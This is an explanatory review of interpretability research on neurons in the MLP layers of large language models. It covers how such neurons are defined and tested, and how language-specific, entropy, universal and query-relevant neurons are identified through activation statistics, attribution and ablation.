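# Language-specific, entropy and query-relevant neurons in the MLP layers of large language models

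## What is a neuron in an MLP layer, and what would show that it encodes something?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN). An MLP layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons, and researchers have sorted some of them into types by what they appear to do. Language-specific neurons respond to one or a few human languages much more than to others. Entropy neurons change how confident a prediction is while barely changing which token ranks first. Query-relevant neurons contribute to the correct answer to one particular question. Judging these labels requires knowing what a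 neuron computes and what counts as evidence that it encodes something.

### One token's path through the model

For the text "The capital of France is", a language model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream, a running sum for each token to which every layer adds its output. A layer can remove earlier information only by adding its negative. Each block begins with an attention layer. Only attention moves information between tokens, so information about "France" can reach the last token, "is", only through attention. The MLP layer then processes each token's vector separately, after a normalisation step, and adds its output to that token's residual stream.

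After the last block comes a final normalisation. In the usual version, LayerNorm, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset; Llama models use a variant without the centring. The unembedding matrix then turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this is a step from 768 numbers to 50,257. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

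p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change these probabilities. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order.

For the MLP layer itself, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give the standard formula:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

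Here x is the normalised residual stream vector, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, and b_in and b_out are learned offsets. The function σ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero; GeLU is a smoother relative. The vector that comes out of σ is usually about four times as long as x, and each of its entries is a neuron. The value of the entry on a given token is the neuron's activation, n_i. One row of W_in holds the neuron's input weights and one column of W_out, w_i, holds its output weights, so the formula is also a sum over neurons:

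MLP(x) = Σ_i n_i w_i + b_out

A neuron in an MLP layer computes one number from the current vector, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream.

### Gated layers, and where studies read the activation

Llama, Mistral, Gemma and many other recent models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, write such a layer as follows, with x as a row vector to the left of the matrices:

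MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW_G) ⊙ xW_U) W_D

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) is close to z for large positive inputs, close to zero for large negative ones, and slightly negative in between. A neuron multiplies its gate output, SiLU(xW_G), by its up-projection, xW_U, and the product scales its output weights in W_D. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that this product, unlike the activation in the plain ReLU formula, can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

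The word "activation" has become ambiguous as a result. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, read it at the gate and count a neuron as active when the gate output is above zero. Chen and colleagues compute their scores at the up-projection, because in their trials this picked out better neurons than the gate did. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use the product, and so does *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text. Some invented values for a single neuron show how far these readings can diverge:

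| Gate input | Gate output | Up-projection | Product | Active by the gate rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 | yes |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 | yes |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 6 | −1.13 | no |

Under the gate rule, the neuron is equally active in the first three rows, but it adds its output vector in the first, subtracts it in the second and does almost nothing in the third. In the last row it counts as inactive but still contributes. Findings from studies that measure activation at different points are therefore not strictly comparable. Setting a neuron to zero is an exception, because the product is zero whichever factor is zeroed.

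Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in much of this research, has 32 MLP layers of 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 neurons in all. Tang and colleagues report about 2.29 million for the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential account of what these neurons do. It treats a neuron's input weights as a key, which detects a pattern in the text so far, and its output weights as a value, which makes certain tokens more likely. The activation measures how well the text matches the key, and the layer adds up the values, each weighted by its neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum.

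Geva and colleagues tested the two halves separately, on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with 4,096 neurons per layer. For the keys, they picked 160 neurons at random and found the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most. They then asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and tended to be topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

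The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output embedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A layer's output also usually depends on more than one neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron in it.

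The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which suggests that a neuron can have more than one meaning. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. Because σ acts on each entry separately, individual neurons are special directions in the layer's vector space, and features may line up with them. But a network can also store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others and spread over many neurons. The features then interfere with one another slightly, which does less harm the more rarely they occur. The paper shows that small artificial networks do store features this way.

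In language models, the degree of mixing seems to depend on how strongly the neuron is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, with the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder units on their strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret over the full range. A label based on a neuron's top examples may therefore be accurate for those examples but poor for the many weaker activations that also count under a rule like "above zero".

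### Selectivity, attribution and intervention

One kind of evidence that a neuron encodes something is selectivity, meaning that the neuron is active on some inputs and not on others. To measure it, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record activations, as Geva and colleagues did for their keys and as Tang and colleagues do for text in seven languages. This can establish a correlation between input and activation, but it cannot show that the output depends on the neuron. Chen and colleagues object that activation-based methods do not tie a neuron to a specific answer. Selectivity can also leave open which property of the input matters. One neuron in Geva's study was most active on text ending in "press", including "players to press" and "at post-game press", and on some text about news that lacked the word. These top examples do not show whether the neuron responds to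 a string of letters or to a subject.

Attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to a particular output, such as the probability of the right answer. The simplest score multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron, so the method is practical even for hundreds of thousands of them. However, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a gradient describes small changes and may mislead about large ones. If the model is already almost certain of an answer, the gradient can be near zero even for a neuron that did much to produce that certainty. Better methods average the gradient over a range of values, or replace the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones, but they do not agree closely with each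 other, so a high score partly reflects the choice of method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two of these methods on six tasks and five models. Of the neurons that either method selected for a task, only about 16% were selected by both.

Intervention changes the neuron and observes what happens to the output. The usual form is ablation, which replaces the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over some reference texts. For a neuron in the last layer, the effect on the residual stream is simple:

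x' = x + (n̄_i − n_i) w_i

where n̄_i is the replacement value. For a neuron further down, all the later layers also recompute their outputs from the altered vector. Researchers can turn the test around too, by keeping a chosen set of neurons and ablating the rest. In this way Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons, counted separately at each token position, nearly reproduced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects.

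Ablation comes closest to showing cause and effect, but the replacement value can itself disrupt the network. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, where later layers lose information they use, from what they call spoofing, where the new value gives those layers wrong information or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that does the least harm. For the median component in GPT-2 Small, on a task about identifying names, that constant caused only 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Their components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, so the figures may not apply to single neurons. Still, they suggest some caution about large effects from zero ablation.

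According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference texts and preserves what they have in common. If those texts are all French, a neuron whose activation marks text as French will keep roughly its usual value, and the ablation will make it seem unimportant.

### Measuring the damage

The most common measure of an ablation's effect is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the model's average loss on a text of N tokens:

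NLL = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(token t | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is exp(NLL). A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has an NLL of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The same rise in NLL increases a high perplexity by more than a low one, so comparisons between languages need some care. If NLL rises by 0.5, a perplexity of 5 becomes about 8.2, and a perplexity of 20 becomes about 33.

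Removing almost any part of a network makes it worse, so a rise in loss after ablation means little without a control. Li and Subramani compare each ablation with that of a random set of the same size and kind, and count only the difference. Tang et al., Chen et al. and Stolfo et al. also use random neurons as a control. This check is necessary but fairly weak. In the model Geva et al. studied, at least half of the neurons in a layer are at zero on a typical input, and zeroing those changes nothing, so ablating any set of active neurons should do more damage than ablating a random set.

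A harder test is whether the ablation damages the target behaviour more than it damages others. Li and Subramani found that sets of attention heads and whole MLP layers often passed the random control but failed this test. With one of their two attribution methods, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. For a neuron labelled "French", the equivalent test is whether ablating it reduces performance in French but not in other languages.

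### Two uses of "entropy"

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy of a probability distribution is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Research on these neurons uses the entropy of two different distributions. Tang and colleagues take the share of tokens on which a neuron is active in each language, rescale the shares to add up to one, and compute their entropy, which they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE). A low LAPE means that the neuron is active mainly for one or two languages. Stolfo and colleagues compute the entropy of the model's output distribution over the whole vocabulary. This entropy describes a prediction rather than a neuron, so it changes from token to token, and a high value means low confidence. Entropy neurons are named after this output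 entropy and have no particular connection with LAPE.

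## Which types of neuron have been reported in MLP layers?

Researchers have reported more than a dozen types of MLP neuron, defined by different properties. They define language-specific neurons mostly by the inputs that activate them, entropy neurons by their effect on the output, and query-relevant neurons by their contribution to one answer. One neuron can belong to several types.

### Types defined by when a neuron is active

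The simplest way to classify neurons is to record when each one is active. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's MLP layers are ungated and use ReLU, so a neuron is active when its output is above zero.

Voita and colleagues found neurons that were never active in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, legal documents and code. They call these dead neurons. Dead neurons made up more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model, but occurred only in the first half of the network. A neuron that responds only to a very rare pattern could also stay inactive throughout the sample, so some of these neurons may not be dead.

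Other neurons in the first half detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams. A neuron counted as a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most detect variants of a single word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Over 80% of them have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect. For example, one neuron that detects "school" makes "district" more likely as the next token and "school" less likely. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current word from the residual stream as it predicts the next one.

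Positional neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues identified them using mutual information, which here measures how much knowing a token's position helps predict whether the neuron is active. In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer are each active over a repeating series of position ranges, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. Positional neurons in the larger models have less precise patterns. Positional neurons do not fit Geva and colleagues' key-value account, in which each neuron matches a pattern in the text.

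The evidence for all three types comes from activation records and output weights, so it does not show how much the model relies on these neurons. The types also depend on the model's design. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and unlike the others, it normalises after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. In a gated model, the gate output is almost never exactly zero, so defining "dead" would require a threshold.

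### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A type found in one model might be an accident of that model's training. To check, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 Medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They took each neuron in one model and found the neuron in each of the other four whose activation correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With 98,304 candidates per model, some good matches will arise by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation that remains after a random matrix has mixed the neurons of each layer together:

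excess correlation of neuron i = mean over models m of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_mixed(i, j)]

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations, and j runs over the neurons of model m. A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold that Gurnee and colleagues concede has no principled basis. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 1.26% of neurons in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

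Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families using several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation is explained by a property of the token, such as whether it contains a digit. The largest family responds to single words or parts of words and is found mainly in the first two layers. It includes neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada. Many are always active on non-English text, so they resemble language-specific neurons but are less specific.

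Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% to 5.71% between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of training, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the output far more than zeroing all the others. That comparison is hard to accept as described, because the others would be about 94% of the model's MLP neurons, and removing them should have wrecked its predictions.

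### Types defined by what a neuron writes

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives one number per vocabulary token, which approximates how the neuron changes that token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues used the shape of this distribution to define three types of neuron. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set; one example acts on tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Prediction neurons become common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons are more common in the last layers. This pattern held across all five GPT-2 Medium models and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

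Labelling a suppression neuron by its activations can give the opposite result from labelling it by its output weights. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine to give a better-calibrated estimate. They did not test this hypothesis by ablation.

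Some neurons have important effects that this multiplication misses. Entropy neurons, named by Gurnee and colleagues, barely alter the logits directly but change the output through the final normalisation. Attention deactivation neurons act on later attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head often attends mostly to a marker at the start of the text that carries no information about the content. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that the median head reads from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens, so attending to the marker nearly switches the head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input to a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

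Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons in gated MLP layers by comparing what each neuron reads with what it writes. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the gate weights only the size of the similarity matters, because flipping the signs of both the up-projection and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. With a cutoff of 0.5, this gives six classes:

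| Up-projection weights compared with output weights | Gate weights aligned with output weights | Gate weights not aligned with output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similar direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly at right angles | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron reduces the direction it detects. The conditional versions do this only when the gate also detects something else. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, enrichment neurons are more common in the early-middle layers and depletion neurons are more common in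 the final layers.

This scheme covers every neuron, whereas the universality study's labels cover a few per cent. But it relies on weights alone, and Gerstner and Schütze leave ablation to future work. Their results also conflict with those for older designs such as GPT-2, where depletion-type neurons sit mostly in early layers. The usual position of a neuron type in ungated models may therefore be a poor guide to its position in gated ones.

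### Types defined by a task

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons that predict the right label in a classification task, such as whether a film review is positive. They used RoBERTa-base, an older model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They first added a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the input and trained only those. They then used each neuron as a classifier by itself: if its activation on a soft prompt was above its average, it "voted" for the positive label. A neuron that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right, so its score is

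predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

averaged over five training runs, with the best soft prompt taken each time. On a set of film reviews from IMDB, the best single neuron reached 92.0%, compared with 91.6% for the whole model with soft prompts. On a three-way task with tweets, a classifier built on the top neurons managed only 56.0% against 70.0%.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of the top-scoring ones. This reduced accuracy much more than adding noise to random neurons did. Accuracy also fell further when the neurons were top-scoring for a similar task than for a different kind of task, which suggests that they are specific to certain kinds of task. However, all the experiments used one model, English text and classification tasks.

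Skill neurons are specific to a whole task, while query-relevant neurons are specific to a single question. Query-relevant neurons closely resemble knowledge neurons, which contribute to the recall of one fact.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes another type, "Wasserstein neurons", whose inputs to the activation function have a distribution far from a bell curve. Setting only the negative inputs to zero in a set of these neurons, 1% of the total, caused large drops on two grammar tests but raised error on other tasks by only about 4% on average. The same change to a much larger set of ordinary neurons, chosen to do equal damage to perplexity, left grammar largely intact but raised error on other tasks by about 11%. The result is also experimental evidence that negative inputs can matter.

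### Language-selective units are something else

The term "language-selective" usually refers to language as opposed to non-language, unlike "language-specific". In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They gave 18 models 240 English sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the strings. They then ablated these units in ten models. Removing the top 1% turned the models' continuations of "The quick brown fox" into gibberish, while removing as many random units left the usual ending intact. Removing even 0.125% noticeably lowered scores on grammar tests.

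AlKhamissi and colleagues took these units from the output of each transformer block, the residual stream, so they are not MLP neurons. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven models. An earlier version of their paper, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), includes a separate search of the outputs of attention and MLP layers. An entry in an MLP layer's output is not a neuron either, because it sums contributions from all the neurons in that layer.

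Papers don't use these terms consistently. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses "language-selective" for neurons that matter more for Chinese than for English, or the reverse. These neurons are language-specific as Tang and colleagues define the term.

### How the types compare and overlap

| Type | Defining test | Usual layers | Models studied | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
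| Dead | Never active on a large, varied text sample | First half | OPT | Activation records |
| Token detector | Active almost only, and almost always, on one to five tokens | First half | OPT | Activation records; output weights oppose the detected tokens |
| Positional | Activity depends on token position | Several, with a first peak in the early layers | OPT | Same pattern in different kinds of text |
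| Prediction or suppression | Output weights raise or lower a small set of logits | Second half; suppression mostly at the end | GPT-2, Pythia | Same layer pattern across five seeds |
| Attention deactivation | Output weights increase a head's attention to the start marker | Before the affected head | GPT-2 Medium | Removing the neuron's input to the head |
| Conditional enrichment | Up-projection and output weights align; gate weights do not | Early-middle | 12 gated models | Consistent weight patterns |
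| Skill | Activation predicts a task's labels | More task-specific in higher layers | RoBERTa-base | Noise harms the task and similar tasks most |
| Language-specific | Low LAPE, or a similar measure of selectivity | First and last few | Llama 2, BLOOM, Mistral | Ablation harms the chosen language most |
| Entropy | Large output weights with little direct effect on logits | Final | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 2 | Effect shrinks when the normalisation scale is held fixed |
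| Token frequency | Shifts logits in proportion to log token frequency | Final | Pythia and others | Ablation changes the distance from overall token frequencies |
| Query-relevant | High attribution for one answer, after removal of shared neurons | Middle | Llama 2, Mistral | Changing the neurons alters the answer's probability |

Gerstner and Schütze picked six neurons in OLMo-7B, one from each of their classes, and all six were also prediction or suppression neurons. One conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the model is leaning towards predicting words like "today" or "nowadays", presumably because "these days" would fit. They chose the six for clarity, so these cases don't establish how common such overlap is.

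A single neuron can have several roles on the output side alone. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's output weights into channels that each promote a different set of tokens. Removing one channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent among those the neuron promoted, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

A neuron can belong to more than one type, which affects how an ablation should be interpreted. Suppose a final-layer neuron is active almost only on French text and its output weights barely affect the logits directly. It would have a low LAPE and would also be an entropy neuron. Ablating it could raise the loss on French but not on other languages, as if it had stored French vocabulary, even though it only adjusted the model's confidence on French text. It would probably not be identified as query-relevant. If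 it contributed to the answers to many French questions, the step that removes shared neurons would discard it, however much it contributed to each answer.

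## How are language-specific neurons found, and where do they lie?

Researchers find language-specific neurons by running a model over text in several languages and picking the neurons whose activations differ most between them. Methods vary in how they define this difference, and two methods applied to the same model can pick largely different neurons. In most models studied so far, the neurons cluster towards the end of the network. Llama 2 has a second cluster, in its first layers, that newer models mostly lack.

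### A neuron that detects French

An early example is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which applied sparse probing to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's internal activations, and a sparse probe is restricted to a few neurons. A probe restricted to one neuron amounts to a cutoff on that neuron's activation. Pythia's MLP layers are ungated, and the study read activations after the GeLU function.

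For languages, they used European Parliament proceedings. They averaged each neuron's activation over each passage and looked for the neuron that best separated French passages from the rest. Precision and recall measure how well a probe does this. Precision is the share of passages it labels French that really are French, and recall is the share of French passages that it labels French.

Averaging over a passage can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns, because both would have a high average on French text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation on every token, and found a neuron that was active on French tokens in general and on little else. They suggest that such neurons help interpret tokens that occur in several contexts. For example, another neuron they found is active on the word "return" only in Go code.

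Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, ablating one French neuron raised that loss by only 0.2%. Loss on other languages barely changed.

Even this neuron does not match the human category exactly, because it is also active on French names in text that is not French. Gurnee and colleagues cannot rule out that some very rare feature unrelated to French also activates it. A sparse probe may also miss neurons that duplicate the information in one already selected. Later methods score every neuron instead.

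### How LAPE works

The most common of these scores is LAPE, which Tang and colleagues compute from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. A neuron's activation probability p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which its gate output is above zero (or, in ungated models such as BLOOM, the output of the activation function). Dividing by the sum over all languages gives the shares q_k, and LAPE is their entropy:

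q_k = p_k / Σ_j p_j

LAPE = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

A neuron then counts as language-specific if its LAPE is among the lowest 1% in the model and its activation probability exceeds a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in Llama-2-70B. A neuron can be specific to several languages if its activation probability exceeds the threshold in each of them.

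Four hypothetical neurons in a model tested on three languages illustrate how the score works. Entropy is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, so its maximum for three languages is ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | LAPE | Above 0.515 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | French |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 | French, Spanish |
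| C | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.51 | none |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.74 | French, Spanish |

Neuron A is a clear candidate for a French neuron. Neuron B is just as active on French but almost as active on the other languages, so its entropy is near the maximum. Neuron D is shared by two languages and still has a fairly low score. Neuron C has the same LAPE as neuron A, because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity and leaves only the ratio of 12 to 1 to 1. But neuron C is inactive on 94% of French tokens, so it is unlikely to do much for French, and the activity threshold excludes it.

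LAPE takes little compute because it needs only a count for each neuron and language. In Tang and colleagues' ablation tests, it separated languages better than a similar score that used average activations. However, the count does not reflect how large the gate output is. The score also has no absolute meaning because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on which languages are compared.

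### Ranking texts by activation

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how well each neuron works as a detector for one language. They used 500 short texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. For a target language such as French, they then ranked all 3,000 texts by that average and computed the average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve.

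Suppose a neuron ranks six texts, three French (F) and three not (O), in the order F, F, O, F, O, O from highest to lowest. Precision is 1 at the first French text, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and their mean, the average precision, is about 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1. The ranking O, O, O, F, F, F also separates French from the rest perfectly, but it scores only 0.38, the lowest possible value.

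For this reason, Kojima and colleagues kept both the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The low-scoring neurons tend to have negative outputs on the target language, which LAPE would treat as inactivity. Kojima and colleagues also tried to make BLOOM, a multilingual model, write in a given language by fixing neurons at their usual values for that language. This worked 93% of the time on average with both groups, compared with 55% with the high-scoring group alone, so the low-scoring neurons also seem to matter.

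Their neurons are not all MLP neurons, though. They count 1,359,872 in Llama-2-7B, almost four times Tang and colleagues' 352,000. Their count works out to 42,496 per layer, which is exactly the total number of outputs from the seven weight matrices in a Llama block, including the four in the attention layer. They therefore seem to have included attention outputs and counted the gate and up-projection of each MLP neuron separately.

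### Measuring what each neuron adds

Parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, scores a neuron by its effect instead of its activity. Its importance for a text is the size of the change in the layer's output when the neuron is switched off:

importance = ‖output with the neuron − output without it‖

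An MLP neuron adds its activation n_i times its output weights w_i to the layer's output, so its importance on a single token is |n_i| ‖w_i‖, the length of the vector it adds. In a gated layer, n_i is the product of the gate output and the up-projection. Zhao and colleagues compute importance for all the neurons in a layer at once, which is why the method's name includes "parallel". They also score rows and columns of the attention matrices, using an approximation based on how much the attention pattern changes.

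A neuron qualifies for a language if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold on every text in a sample of that language. This rule does not compare languages, so a neuron that adds a large vector on every text in every language would also pass. Showing that the selected neurons are language-specific therefore requires other evidence.

The main test was summarising news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons selected for each language, about 0.13% of the total, in Mistral and in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2. The average score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Switching off the same number of random neurons barely changed the scores. The selected neurons are therefore vital for writing in the language, but switching off neurons vital for all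 languages would produce the same result.

In a separate, more informative test on reading comprehension, switching off selected neurons in the early layers lowered performance by 14% in languages other than English but left English stable. Zhao and colleagues also trained only the selected neurons on 400 documents, and report an average gain across their tasks of 3.6% for languages with plenty of training data and 2.3% for those with little.

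### Comparing whole distributions

The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the full range of gate outputs, including negative ones. For each neuron, it builds a histogram of the gate output in each language from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It then measures how far the histograms of each pair of languages overlap:

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

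Here p_k(v) is the density of the gate output v in language k, no longer an activation probability. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

The method next divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other is as small as possible. Suppose a neuron has an overlap of 0.10 between French and English, 0.15 between French and German, and 0.85 between English and German. Separating French leaves a largest overlap of 0.15 between the groups, while separating English or German leaves 0.85, so the best division puts French on its own. The method then assigns the neuron to the languages in the smaller group, here French.

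The neuron is selected only if this largest overlap is below a cutoff (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B). A selected neuron is single-language if the smaller group contains one language and multi-language otherwise. With the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used, the method found 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. It selected nearly the same neurons with several other measures of the distance between distributions, and with histograms of 50 to 800 bins.

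LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in the same model, and only 989 of them were among the 2,972 single-language neurons. The study replaced each neuron's gate output with its average over text in the other languages and measured the rise in NLL. Per neuron, replacing the single-language neurons raised NLL in the target language 4.9 times as much as replacing LAPE's neurons on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a set of translated sentences. The effect was most specific to the target language for the neurons that both methods selected.

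The intervention also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice reading questions, where the intact model scored 47%. Accuracy in the target language fell by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's neurons. Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed in either case.

The two methods differ most on English. LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, and replacing their activations raised the NLL on English by only 0.004. The distribution-aware method found 188 English neurons, and replacing their activations raised the NLL by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. About 70% of these neurons have a negative average gate output on English text. SiLU never falls far below zero, so these neurons are nearly inactive on English, while their gate output is typically well above zero on other languages.

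LAPE cannot pick out neurons like these. Even a neuron that is never active on English and equally active on the other six languages has a LAPE of ln 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages. One could equally call it a "not English" neuron. Steering experiments support that reading. Manipulating the English neurons with negative averages switched the model's output from English to another language in 75% of cases on average, compared with 15% for those with positive averages. Both interventions also set neurons of the new language to their usual values.

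The damage depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting the English neurons to zero instead raises the NLL on English by only 0.011, because zero is close to their normal value on English text. Setting them to their average on other languages gives later layers a false signal that the text is not English. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and it can do harm even if processing English does not require these neurons.

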